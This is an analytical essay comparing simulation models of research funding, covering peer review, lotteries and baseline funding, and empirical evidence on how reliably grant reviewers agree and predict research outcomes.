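If reviewers could see everything, *best_visible* would be the same rule as *best*, which performs about as well as *lotto* on large landscapes with all three dynamics. Better reviewers could therefore match the lottery but not do much better. Avin's results show a clear lead for *best* only when "winner takes it all" operates alone, although he writes that selection by merit performs best under full vision.

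To judge whether two or three steps fairly describes real reviewers, Avin uses the medical school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues. He reads its novelty scale as the share of a proposal's key terms that were new to the literature, with scores highest when about half were new, and converts those shares into steps on the map.

The experiment does not support that calculation, because its novelty scale only ranks proposals against each other. A librarian described each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. Boudreau and colleagues then calculated what share of the possible pairs of those keywords had never appeared together in published research, and ranked the proposals by that share. A score of 70 per cent therefore means that a proposal was more novel than about 70 per cent of the others. A proposal could score that high with a small share of new pairs if most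 of the others had even smaller shares. The experiment does not measure how much content two neighbouring projects share, so it cannot show how many steps reviewers can see. Two steps might still be about right, but Avin has no measurement to support that figure.

The experiment does show a substantial penalty for novelty. Boudreau and colleagues analysed 689 scores for proposals from inside the university. After allowing for topic, presentation and the applicants' publication records, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel on a ten-point scale, a difference of about one standard deviation. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

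Avin's reviewers are much harsher. In the first year of a simulation with a vision range of two, about 72 per cent of applications are out of sight and have no chance under *best_visible*. Reducing that share to a fifth would take a vision range of about nine steps, well above the two to three at which *lotto* wins. This comparison is rough, and it may be unfair to Avin because real applicants probably keep their strangest ideas to themselves. If so, the experiment missed the proposals that reviewers would have liked least. But the comparison gives some reason to think that *best_visible* exaggerates how short-sighted peer review is.

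Other findings from the same experiment suggest the opposite problem with the model's reviewers, that they are too good at judging familiar work. In the model, everyone who can judge a project agrees on its exact value. In the experiment, the experts whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than the most distant reviewers did. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked proposals by the closest experts' scores alone, the average proposal moved about 32 places out of 150.

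Reviewers also disagreed no more about very novel proposals than about conventional ones. Avin takes this to mean that unfamiliarity makes reviewers more biased but not more uncertain. If so, funders can't solve the problem by adding reviewers, because averaging their scores reduces random errors but not the bias they share.

### Safe grants and renewed grants

The fifth experiment responded to a worry from one of the article's referees. A government may want something to show for each grant every year, and a lottery might produce a high total through a few triumphs and a great many duds. Avin therefore compared the contributions of individual projects on a 150 by 150 landscape. With "winner takes it all" alone, the worry was justified, because *best_visible* gave a better guarantee of minimum quality than *lotto* did. With all three dynamics, most or all of this advantage disappeared. (Avin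 describes it as gone when he reports the results and as small when he discusses them.)

Crowding is again the likely reason. Reviewers favour promising areas where others are already working, so a nearby breakthrough will fairly often reduce what the projects they choose contribute. Avin concludes that judging science one project at a time may be counterproductive. This conclusion depends on the assumption that breakthroughs reduce the value of the work around them. In simulations without that assumption, reviewers did provide some safety.

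In the sixth experiment, Avin measured how often researchers had their grants renewed. His motive was partly cynical. If nobody can tell whether a funder chose the best projects, the funder may prefer to keep supporting the same people and advertise what they have already achieved. He compared the rules on the same landscape with all three dynamics. *Oldboys* and *best_visible* had high renewal rates and low total significance, while *lotto*, *triage* and *best* had low renewal rates and high total significance.

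Some of these rates follow directly from the rules. *Oldboys* renews every grant. Under *lotto*, about one established researcher in five wins again. Under *triage*, established researchers' next projects are always in view, so they can compete only for the half of the grants that reviewers award, and at most about half of them can win again. The low rate under *best* is more informative, because it shows that even a funder that knew the present value of every project would usually replace a researcher who had just finished one, since some newcomer was proposing something better.

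Avin argues that newcomers have no intellectual or material investment from earlier projects and are more likely to work on neglected topics. However, he built this into the simulations as an assumption, and also assumed that experience makes nobody better at research. He accepts that the benefits of funding experienced people would count against his results. If a second grant in the same area usually produced better work than the first, a high renewal rate could mean that the funder was choosing well.

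## Do the results survive when the assumptions change?

A lottery did well in Avin's simulations partly because it funded many newcomers, who propose projects all over the landscape. Sakamoto, an evolutionary biologist, doubts that real newcomers would do this and also objects that the model removes researchers too readily, since scientists do not normally leave research after losing one competition.

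Sakamoto also objects that Avin left out baseline funding, an older alternative to competition in which every researcher receives a small, steady sum, often through a block grant to a university. Like a lottery, baseline funding has no bias against strange ideas and costs little to run, but it doesn't leave most researchers with nothing.

### Putting both schemes in one model

Sakamoto's landscape measures 101 by 101 points and has four fairly narrow hills, with slightly bumpy ground between them. Twenty researchers start at random points, and the funder distributes 50 units of money at each step. One unit pays for one project on average, but the number finished varies by chance, so a researcher with 1.5 units might finish three in a step or none. After each project, the researcher moves to the most significant adjoining point. A finished project loses 90 per cent of its value.

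The funder awards a share p of the money by competition, dividing it equally among the five researchers whose projects yielded the most in the previous step. It divides the rest equally among Nn researchers chosen at random. If Nn is 5, this is a lottery in which each researcher has a one-in-four chance of winning. If Nn is 20, every researcher gets an equal share, so it is baseline funding.

If p is 0.4, the five top performers receive 4 units each, which leaves 30 units. A lottery gives 6 units to each of its five winners, while baseline funding gives 1.5 units to each of the 20 researchers. Either way, a researcher receives an average of 1.5 units per step from this part of the budget.

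Competition in this model rewards past results, whereas Avin's reviewers judged proposals and could see only a certain distance. Sakamoto argues that the difference matters little because both methods favour areas already known to be productive. But rewarding past results is harder on newcomers, who have none and so in practice depend on non-competitive money to get started. Under *best_visible*, Avin's stand-in for peer review, a newcomer with a good proposal in a familiar area could win at once.

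Researchers leave after d steps in a row without finishing a project, and a newcomer replaces each of them. Sakamoto sets d at 2. With probability q, which Sakamoto calls the openness of the field, the newcomer comes from another discipline and starts at a random point. Otherwise the newcomer comes from a laboratory in the field and starts at the same point as one of its current researchers. Avin's newcomers always start at a random point, which corresponds to a q of 1.

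### Open fields and closed fields

Sakamoto ran most settings 1,000 times, compared with Avin's five. In a completely open field, with q at 1, the community discovered the most throughout the simulation when p was 0.6 or 0.8. It made little difference whether the rest of the money went to a lottery or to baseline funding. With very little competition, researchers found all the hills early but were slow to exploit them. With competition alone, they quickly used up the hills they knew about and took a long time to find the others.

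Sakamoto's simulations are better evidence for a mixed system than Avin's, because a mixture beat both extremes in them, whereas *triage* did not clearly beat a pure lottery in Avin's. One likely reason is that a major discovery in Sakamoto's model does not lower the value of the projects around it, so sending several people to the same hill does less harm.

In a completely closed field, with q at 0, the community did better the more money went to competition rather than a lottery, and it did best with no lottery. With baseline funding, a mixture still worked best. The best p was 0.6 or 0.8 in the short run and 0.2 or 0.4 in the long run. Baseline funding did clearly better than a lottery at every level of competition below 100 per cent, except over very short periods.

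Every departure from a closed field removes one line of work and duplicates another, so after enough departures everyone is working in the same few places. Under competition, those places are around the hills, but under a lottery they are wherever the winners happened to be, which may be on flat ground. Baseline funding slows this process because fewer people leave.

Pure competition succeeds in a closed field because it shuts out newcomers. When all the money depends on past results, the five researchers who get the first grants keep them forever, as under Avin's *oldboys* rule, and they remain spread out because they started in different places. In a version of the model that ran for thousands of steps, allocating 5 per cent of the money by lottery let newcomers in, and the rate of discovery in a closed field fell from 130 to 86. Sakamoto considers pure competition of this kind unrealistic,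 since real researchers eventually retire and have to be replaced.

Between these extremes, Sakamoto found the best value of p for each level of openness and compared results after 50 steps. Baseline funding was well ahead when fewer than about one newcomer in five came from outside. Above that level, the lottery was slightly ahead. When one newcomer in 20 came from another field, the best share for competition alongside a lottery dropped from 100 per cent to about half, so even a few outsiders made a lottery worth having. Sakamoto also let the funder combine a lottery with baseline funding, but the best results nearly always came from using only one of the two.

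Sakamoto concludes that baseline funding is the safer general policy because nobody knows how open a given field is. In the long-running version of the model, replacing baseline funding with a lottery cut the rate of discovery by more than half in the worst cases, which were closed fields with little competitive funding. In open fields, the same change raised the rate of discovery by less than 15 per cent.

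### How long does an unfashionable researcher last?

The two schemes give a researcher the same average income, so the difference comes from how they spread it over time. Sakamoto works this out for a researcher in a poor area who never wins competitive money. If α is the probability that this researcher finishes nothing in a given step, the expected number of steps before leaving is

(1 − α^d) / (α^d (1 − α))

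The same formula gives the average number of coin tosses before a run of d tails. With a fair coin, α is 0.5, and it takes six tosses on average to get two tails in a row.

A researcher can finish nothing for two reasons. One is losing the draw, which has a probability of 1 − Nn/N, where N is the total number of researchers. The other is winning the draw but completing no project with the money. The model uses a Poisson distribution, the standard description of events that occur at a steady average rate, under which someone with m units finishes nothing with probability e^(−m). Each winner receives (1 − p)R/Nn units, where R is the total budget, so

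α = (1 − Nn/N) + (Nn/N) × exp(−(1 − p)R/Nn)

With p at 0.4, a lottery with five winners gives each winner 6 units. The probability of finishing nothing, α, is 0.75 + 0.25 × e^(−6), or about 0.751, and almost all of it comes from losing the draw. With d at 2, the researcher lasts about 3.1 steps. Under baseline funding nobody loses the draw, so α is e^(−1.5), or about 0.223, and the researcher lasts about 24.6 steps.

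The table shows the formula's results for numbers of winners between these two cases. The last column is the expected number of steps multiplied by 1.5, the average number of projects per step.

| Researchers sharing the 30 units | Units each | Chance of finishing nothing in a step | Expected steps before leaving | Expected projects before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (lottery) | 6 | 0.751 | 3.1 | 5 |
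| 10 | 3 | 0.525 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.352 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 20 (baseline) | 1.5 | 0.223 | 24.6 | 37 |

Putting more money into the lottery would hardly help. With five winners, three in four researchers get nothing in any given step, so even an unlimited budget could not raise the expected stay above 3.1 steps without more winners. Sakamoto proves that survival always increases with the number of recipients, as long as some of the money is non-competitive, and the proof does not depend on the shape of the landscape.

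But longer survival is useful only if the researchers who stay would explore more than their replacements. About 15 of the 20 researchers have no competitive grant at any time. If they last 3.1 steps each, about five of them leave in every step. If they last 24.6 steps, fewer than one does. The lottery therefore brings in about five newcomers per step, who have new starting points in an open field but copy someone else's in a closed one. If one newcomer in five is an outsider, the lottery still adds about one new starting point per step. That may be why it catches up with baseline funding at roughly this level of openness.

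The size of baseline funding's advantage also depends on details that Sakamoto had to choose, such as how many idle steps researchers can survive. If they could survive seven instead of two, perhaps because a university paid their salaries, they would last about 26 steps under the lottery, which is as long as they last under baseline funding when they can survive only two. Baseline funding would still extend their stay much further, but researchers who already stay that long need it less.

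The model also assumes that any sum of money, however small, buys some research. Sakamoto acknowledges that very small grants may pay for nothing in practice. If a project needed at least 2 units at once and researchers could not save, a baseline grant of 1.5 units would be useless, and everyone without competitive money would leave after two steps. The lottery would then keep researchers longer than baseline funding would. A theorist who needs only time to think could still use a grant too small to be of any use to someone who has to run a laboratory.

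The benefit of baseline funding also depends on the landscape. It helps researchers survive while they cross low ground, and Sakamoto found that this advantage shrank as the hills became wider and the valleys smaller. Sakamoto tested two, four and six hills, whereas Avin's landscape, which is about the same size, has 100. Few researchers on Avin's landscape would be far from a hill, so baseline funding would probably help them less, but nobody has run that comparison.

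Both models also use fairly smooth landscapes. Sakamoto defends this by pointing out that an innovative paper usually leads to a chain of others along similar lines, which would not happen if the smallest change to a project could ruin it. The random bumps in Sakamoto's model reach only one-thirtieth of the height of a hill, so they hardly test the assumption. A much rougher landscape would probably weaken the case for competition, because success with one project would be a weaker guide to the value of the next.

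### Where else could newcomers go?

Sakamoto's newcomers either copy an existing researcher exactly or land anywhere on the map, but real careers mostly fall somewhere in between. *Utility, Impact, Fashion and Lobbying* (Sobkowicz, 2017) models some of these intermediate cases. Each square on its map is a whole research area, and an area's appeal depends on its usefulness to society, recent breakthroughs and lobbying by senior scientists. Some young researchers choose among the ten most attractive areas. The others join any area with at least one senior scientist, as students do when they follow a supervisor.

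In the same model, researchers who go too long without a grant also quit, but before that they may move to a neighbouring area, which takes a year of retraining. Some go where the funding is, and others move at random, including into areas where nobody works. Failed applicants therefore do some of the exploring, whereas in Avin's model they leave and their ideas are lost. If rejection pushes people into new areas in real life, peer review may produce more exploration than Avin's *best_visible* does.

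In Sobkowicz's model, grants within each area go to applicants at random, with better odds for senior scientists. Sobkowicz did not compare peer review with a lottery. A second version, built from British grant records for 2007 to 2016, reproduced several features of Britain's research community. The rules for newcomers are therefore at least compatible with how one real system developed. Avin and Sakamoto do not try to show this for their own rules.

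### Adding data to the landscape

Most landscape models are meant to show only that something could happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a model can do this without matching any real community, but many philosophers want evidence of a match before they use a simulation to recommend changes to science. In *A Mid-Level Approach to Modeling Scientific Communities*, Harnagel (2018) tried to bring the funding models closer to that standard by building publication statistics and findings from studies of peer review into an epistemic landscape. Harnagel calls the model "mid-level" because it lies between an abstract simulation and a detailed copy of a particular field.

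On a landscape that changes over time, a pure lottery and a modified one (usually a draw after some screening of the applications) both performed about as well as perfect selection. This agrees with Avin's result for *best* and *lotto*, which critics could otherwise attribute to invented numbers. Harnagel cautiously concludes that funders should explore randomness further through pilot studies.

However, a model with realistic inputs can still make unrealistic predictions. Testing the predictions would require finding a field whose funder had changed its rules and checking whether the field then changed as the model predicted. The argument for lotteries also needs evidence about how valuable unfunded projects would have been. Publication statistics can't provide it because they describe only research that people carried out.

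### Simulated scientists who make their own choices

The researchers in Avin's and Sakamoto's models all follow one mechanical rule. *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to simulate researchers who choose their own topics, submit papers, review one another's work and apply for grants. The study ran 61 simulated worlds with more than 40,000 researchers in total. The simulated researchers choose real computer science papers from 2016 to 2025 to submit as their own instead of writing new ones, so reviewers have real abstracts to judge.

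The main study of careers followed 5,000 simulated researchers in each of three worlds for ten years. A fifth of them were explorers, who preferred to move to distant topics. Another fifth were cautious explorers, who often changed topic but stayed close to what they knew. The rest were exploiters, who mostly continued their earlier work. Everyone began with 100 units of money. A year of research cost 10 units, resubmitting a rejected paper cost 5, and a grant paid 20. Researchers who ran out of money left, and nobody replaced them.

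At first, explorers were more likely than the others to remain active, but by the tenth year only 41.1 per cent were still active, compared with about 53 per cent of the cautious explorers and exploiters. They had more papers rejected and won less grant money. In a set of trial worlds, conferences accepted 29.8 per cent of explorers' papers, 37.2 per cent of cautious explorers' and 39.2 per cent of exploiters'. The explorers fell behind without any explicit rule against them, since Jin and colleagues left off an optional penalty for applicants who strayed from their earlier topics.

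The prices help explain why the reversal came late. The starting money would pay for ten years of research by someone who never won a grant and never resubmitted a paper, so explorers could do badly for years before having to leave. With half as much money at the start, they would probably have begun leaving much sooner. Savings protect them for a while, as a longer waiting period would in Sakamoto's model, but the protection ends if panels keep preferring other people for new grants.

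Weak work alone does not explain why the explorers left. Papers furthest from their authors' recent research were accepted 21.8 per cent of the time, against 48.0 per cent for those closest to it. But once accepted, the distant papers averaged 1.98 citations within three years, and the close ones 0.95. Multiplying acceptance rate by citations gives about 0.43 citations per distant submission and 0.46 per close one. A distant submission therefore produced almost as many citations on average, but its author took a much greater risk of rejection. This gives the funder a reason to bear some of the risk, if simulated citations are a fair measure of value.

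In other simulations, Jin and colleagues changed how common each type of researcher was. Communities of mostly explorers covered a wider range of topics at first but later became less diverse as explorers left. Over the whole decade, communities of mostly cautious explorers spread their work more evenly than communities of mostly explorers did. The difference averaged less than 0.02 a year on a diversity scale from 0 to 1, compared with a gap of 0.11 between cautious explorers and exploiters.

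A field can also publish more while losing researchers. When each simulated project could produce two papers instead of one, with the number of grants fixed, university researchers published 63 per cent more papers. But the share of the original researchers still active after ten years fell from 39 to 24 per cent. Over a short enough period, a funding rule that drives researchers out could therefore score better on Avin's measure of total significance.

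Jin and colleagues simulated only grants that went to the applicants a panel ranked highest, so they did not test a lottery. Their closest test compared applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. They found no detectable difference in the two groups' funding over the next three years, but the estimate was uncertain, and its range included an advantage of more than half a grant. Three years is also too short for most researchers to run out of money, and none of these applicants left during the comparison.

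It is also unclear how closely the simulated reviewers resemble human ones. All of them were copies of Qwen3-32B, a language model released in 2025. They worked from a title, an abstract and a list of topics, with instructions to give most papers low scores. Their treatment of distant papers resembles the penalty for novelty that Boudreau and colleagues found among human reviewers, but the effect on careers could still differ in size.

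### What depends on the newcomers

Avin's case for lotteries over peer review is much weaker if newcomers start where existing researchers work. If all newcomers started at the same points as their teachers, reviewers could see every proposal, and *best_visible* would choose the same projects as *best*. *Triage* would have no proposals to enter in its lottery. A pure lottery might still help by spreading people out, but it could no longer fund ideas that reviewers couldn't judge, because nobody would propose any.

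In a partly open field where only one newcomer in five came from elsewhere, the share of applications out of view at the start of Avin's simulations would fall from about 72 per cent to about 14 per cent, and *triage* would have trouble filling its reserved half of the grants.

Avin found that the more successful rules renewed few grants. This finding is just as sensitive to the model's assumptions, because rapid replacement of researchers destroys diversity in Sakamoto's closed field. A funder therefore can't tell whether its renewal rate is too high without knowing what the replacements would work on.

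The case for keeping some money out of competition holds up better when the assumptions change. In Sakamoto's model, it holds for open fields with either a lottery or baseline funding, and for closed fields if the funder chooses baseline funding. Avin and Harnagel both find that a lottery can match perfect selection, but only on landscapes that change as research proceeds. All three models assume a landscape where similar projects are close together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they started from different assumptions. None of them can show whether real fields have valuable areas of research far from anyone's current work.

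A funder can at least investigate openness. Application records show how many first-time applicants trained in another discipline, and the funder could check how much their proposals resemble work already under way. These records might still underestimate the number of outsiders, because some people with unfamiliar ideas may not apply until the funder announces that it no longer relies on reviewers alone.

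## How well can reviewers tell which research will succeed?

In Avin's *best_visible* rule, his stand-in for peer review, reviewers know exactly what familiar projects are worth and nothing about unfamiliar ones. We can compare real reviewers with this by asking separately whether they agree with each other, whether their scores predict results, and whether they mark down unfamiliar work. Agreement and accuracy are separate questions because reviewers who share a prejudice can agree on a wrong score, and a funder can get a useful ranking by averaging scores even when reviewers often disagree.

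### Do reviewers agree?

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, estimated how much luck affected the 2009 grants of Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, which funded 620 of 2,705 proposals using panels of seven to 13 members. They simulated slightly different panels by repeatedly resampling the real members' scores at random, so that some members counted twice and others not at all, and ranking the proposals again each time. In these simulations, 255 proposals (9 per cent) were always funded, 1,662 (61 per cent) never were and 788 (29 per cent) sometimes were. So 365 of the 620 proposals that had won funding (59 per cent) would have lost under at least one simulated version of their panel.

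A winner counted as "sometimes funded" if it fell below the line in even one draw, however safe it was in the others, so the 59 per cent figure is not the typical winner's chance of losing. But the draws may understate the role of luck, because they reuse scores from people who had sat through the same discussion. Graves and colleagues expected two independent panels to differ more. Results were steadier for losing proposals, four in five of which did not reach the line in any draw.

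Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reproduced the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about the applications' quality, and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the investigators as saying that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score.

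According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, all the applications in the study had won NIH money, some immediately and the others after revision. Reviewers therefore had the hard task of separating excellent proposals from good ones, and might have agreed much more if the set had included bad ones.

In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), discussion made reviewers on the same panel agree more, but different panels still did not agree with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was -0.05.

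Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied a wider range of proposals. They collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed 89,284 of them. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review it ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging helps, and if one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

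kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

At the Research Council of Norway, r was 0.23 and each application had about 3.5 reviews, which gives a reliability of about 0.5. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for "good", would take 11 reviewers per application there and 8 to 14 across the four funders.

Scores with a reliability of 0.5 could still predict results fairly well. The correlation between a score and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, which here is about 0.71.

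Training reviewers to be equally strict would do little to reduce disagreement between them in Norway. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing differences in reviewers' overall harshness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed somewhat more than general panel members did.

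Reviewers reportedly agree much more in some schemes. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found that experts judging proposals for a European Union research scheme generally gave very similar scores. But similar scores are useful only if they also separate good proposals from bad. Reviewers' scores at the Foundation Dam, one of the four Norwegian funders, were closer together than at the other three, but reliability was the lowest because most applications received similar scores.

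Reviewers seem to agree more easily on what to reject than on what to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81 to 82 per cent of the weaker cases but only 33 to 35 per cent of the strongest. Part of this gap comes from the scale. Scores from 1.0 to 1.9 counted as fundable and scores from 2.0 to 5.0 did not, so two reviewers could differ by much more on a weak application and still both reject it.

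### Do better scores lead to better research?

*Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (Lauer, Danthi and colleagues, 2015) followed 6,873 new cardiovascular research grants that one NIH institute awarded between 1980 and 2011. The grants led to 62,468 articles, 22 per cent of which were among the most-cited tenth of articles on the same topic from the same year. Lauer and colleagues then tested whether better-ranked grants were more likely to produce such an article.

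The usual measure of how well a ranking predicts success is the area under the curve. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen grant that produced a top article was ranked above a randomly chosen grant that did not, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a coin toss. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports a value of 0.52 in this case.

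The panels ranked the winners barely better than chance, although the winners' articles as a group did more than twice as well as the average article. Reviewers may have been good at removing weak proposals but not at ranking the rest. The high share of top articles could also be due to the money itself or to the general quality of NIH applicants.

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, found more support for reviewers' judgement in a much larger set of 137,215 NIH grants. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, roughly the percentage of competing applications that did as well or better, so low scores are good. Li and Agha compared grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year and controlled for the applicants' publications, earlier grants and institutions. A score about ten points worse was associated with 7.3 per cent fewer publications, 14.8 per cent fewer citations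 and 22.1 per cent fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1 per cent. Reviewers were therefore doing more than rewarding famous names, and were, if anything, better at spotting the most influential work than at predicting citations in general.

A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. The scores had an area under the curve of 0.54 for predicting which grants would earn more citations than the median. They explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations, and 17 per cent of the grants with a perfect score of zero earned no citations.

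These results are compatible because research grants vary widely in what they produce. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A difference of 14.8 per cent is about 43 citations, less than a tenth of that standard deviation. It would be hard to notice when comparing two grants, but an agency that awards thousands would gain a good deal from it. In both analyses, scores were most informative at the very top. Fang and colleagues found that grants scoring 2 or better earned clearly more citations than the rest, while between 3 and 20 a slightly better score made no reliable difference.

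Abandoning the ranking would also save less than Gillies's argument about reviewers' time suggests. Graves and colleagues estimated that applicants bore 85 per cent of the cost of the Australian funding round, since a typical proposal took 22 working days to prepare. Reviewing accounted for 9 per cent. Most of the cost would therefore remain if a lottery still required full proposals.

### Why the winners cannot settle it

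Lauer, Li and Agha, and Fang and their colleagues studied only funded grants. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) argued in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* that such studies cannot show how well peer review works. Both worked for the NIH office that manages most of its reviews, so they had a stake in the question, but their argument is sound.

The main problem with comparing reviewers' scores to the results of funded research is that the winners have similar scores. Of the 39,337 applications Lindner and Nakamura examined, 17.4 per cent won grants, and 97 per cent of the winners scored in the top 30 per cent. Such a narrow range can make a strong relationship between scores and results look weak. They give the example of a selection test for pilots, which had a correlation of 0.64 with completing the training. Among the 13 per cent with the best scores, the correlation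 was only 0.18.

The few winners with poor scores are also unusual. About 15 per cent of the grants went to applications that would have lost on scores alone but that NIH staff found promising. The staff also negotiated changes before awarding grants, so a low score may reflect flaws that the researchers later fixed. Both practices make the scores look less accurate than they were. But the lower-scoring winners also had more money and time cut from their projects, which could have reduced their output and had the opposite effect.

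The objection matters less for Fang and colleagues' study, which tested whether reviewers could rank proposals that were already strong. An agency that can fund only one application in ten faces that task. But a study of funded proposals alone can't show whether reviewers rejected better ones. Li and Agha thought it unlikely that the NIH systematically did so, since better scores went with more influential work among the funded proposals. That conclusion assumes that reviewers judge the proposals they dislike as accurately as the ones they like, and Gillies's central complaint is that they don't.

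Funders occasionally support proposals that fall below their usual funding line. Wang describes a study that compared 165 grants an NIH institute made when a government stimulus programme relaxed the line with 458 that had qualified normally. The two groups did not clearly differ in citation impact per million dollars. This fits the idea that a proposal just below the line is about as good as one just above it, though the samples were too small to show that they were equal.

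### Golden tickets and rejected papers

Most rejected proposals never become research, so nobody can compare their scores with their results. Rejected papers are easier to study, because the research already exists and other scientists can still cite it. Wang used this fact to test a funding rule called the golden ticket, which lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one programme a golden ticket since 2017. The US National Science Foundation proposed trials of the rule in its budget request for 2027.

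The rationale for golden tickets is that averaging scores works against bold ideas. If one reviewer sees promise that the others miss, the proposal's average score will be mediocre, and it will lose to one that no reviewer objected to. A golden ticket would get it funded. But a single high score may instead come from a reviewer who was in a generous mood or made a mistake, in which case the average is the better guide.

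Wang studied 10,625 papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. ICLR publishes individual reviewers' scores for both rejected and accepted papers. The main analysis leaves out 2020, when the conference used a different scale. Wang asked which rejected papers ICLR would have accepted under various rules if it had had room for 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent more papers each year. Wang measured each paper's outcome by its citation percentile, which is its rank by citations over two years among submissions from the same year.

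Wang represented a golden ticket by the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores, adjusted for the average score and the number of reviewers. A paper ranks high on this measure if one reviewer liked it far more than anyone else. The table shows how each rule compared with a lottery among all the rejected papers when there were 10 per cent more places.

| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
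|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Unusually strong support from one reviewer | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Ranking by average score beat the lottery at every budget, and by more when places were scarcer. The gain was 10.69 points with 1 per cent more places, 8.27 with 2 per cent and 6.99 with 5 per cent. Selecting by strong support from one reviewer did about as well as the lottery at the 10 per cent budget. Wang counted two rules as equivalent if they differed by less than five points, a margin chosen after seeing preliminary results. At the 5 per cent budget, the estimate was too uncertain to establish equivalence.

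The highest single score did well only because papers with one high score tend to have a high average too, and its advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average. Wang also paired papers from the same year with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the difference in citations was 0.17 points, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76. A lone supporter's score therefore seems to add little information beyond the average.

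A reviewer with a real golden ticket may know more than a score can express. Nearly 62 per cent of the rejected papers had at least one reviewer who scored them above the estimated bar for acceptance, so such support is common. A reviewer who could rescue only one proposal per round would have to choose carefully, and Wang could not simulate that choice from ICLR's anonymous records. The case for golden tickets also rests on rare breakthroughs, but Wang compared averages, so a rule that found one extraordinary paper among hundreds of poor ones would look bad.

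The advantage of the average score is real but modest. The gain of 6.63 points is about a quarter of the standard deviation of citation percentiles among the rejected papers, which was about 26 points. A paper chosen by average score would have more citations than one drawn at random roughly 57 times in 100. The lottery was also easy to beat, because it drew from every rejected paper, including very weak ones. Real grant lotteries usually draw from proposals that have passed some quality check, and the average score might have had a smaller advantage over such a lottery.

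Scores for grant proposals would probably predict less than ICLR's scores, because ICLR's reviewers could read the results, while grant reviewers have to guess them. Wang could verify later citations for only 69.8 per cent of the rejected papers. The share was at least 96 per cent for the years up to 2021 but only 55 to 61 per cent from 2022 onwards. Wang tried three assumptions about the missing papers, and the advantage of the average score stayed between about 5 and 10 points, but no assumption can rule out that the missing papers include some important ones that were overlooked.

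Citations are a poor measure of value for testing reviewers' judgment, because the people who cite machine-learning papers come from the same community as the people who review them. If that community undervalues an unusual approach, papers that use it will receive both low scores and few citations, and the reviewers will appear to have judged them correctly.

### Do reviewers penalise unfamiliar work?

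Wang did not measure how unusual the papers were, and reviewer disagreement is a poor indicator of novelty. A study of 49 journals that Wang cites found that reviewers disagreed about equally over novel and conventional work, much as Boudreau and colleagues had found with medical proposals. An unfamiliar idea that most reviewers dislike may not have even one supporter to use a golden ticket on it.

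Tartari and Kolympiris's *Peer review for science funding* describes a Swiss programme in which scientists with a record of novel research were more likely to apply than others but less likely to win. It also describes field experiments in which reviewers became more conservative after seeing one another's opinions. Wang cites recent evidence that NIH panels penalise researchers who change direction when they apply to renew a grant.

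Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argue that competition makes this worse, because when money is short a single negative reviewer can keep a proposal from being funded, and both applicants and reviewers become cautious. They give this as one reason for drawing lots among good proposals. Their argument is plausible, but they support the claim that panels miss transformative work mainly by citing these incentives and a Nobel laureate's complaint. Li and Agha's results suggest otherwise, since the best-scored grants produced the most papers in the top thousandth. However, a paper can be very highly cited without being unconventional, and the boldest proposals may be missing from their data because they were never funded.

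Showing that such penalties are mistakes would require funding a random sample of novel proposals and following their results. Lindner and Nakamura similarly say that a proper test of peer review in general would need projects chosen at random from the whole range of applications.

### What this means for the vision range

Real panels rank strong proposals only slightly better than chance, whereas the reviewers in Avin's model rank every visible project perfectly. Adding random errors to their rankings would make *best_visible* less accurate, but it could also reduce the crowding that hurts it, because reviewers would not all send people to the same hill.

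The assumption that reviewers know nothing beyond a short distance also looks too strict. Tartari and Kolympiris describe a study of the NIH in which reviewers were better informed about projects close to their own field, but also more biased about them. This supports the idea that knowledge declines with distance, but not that it stops suddenly. Wang's results show that reviewers' scores still contain information about work they reject. But all the papers came from one field, and many of the rejected ones were probably familiar to the reviewers. A better test would be whether average scores predict citations as well for the most unusual papers as for ordinary ones.

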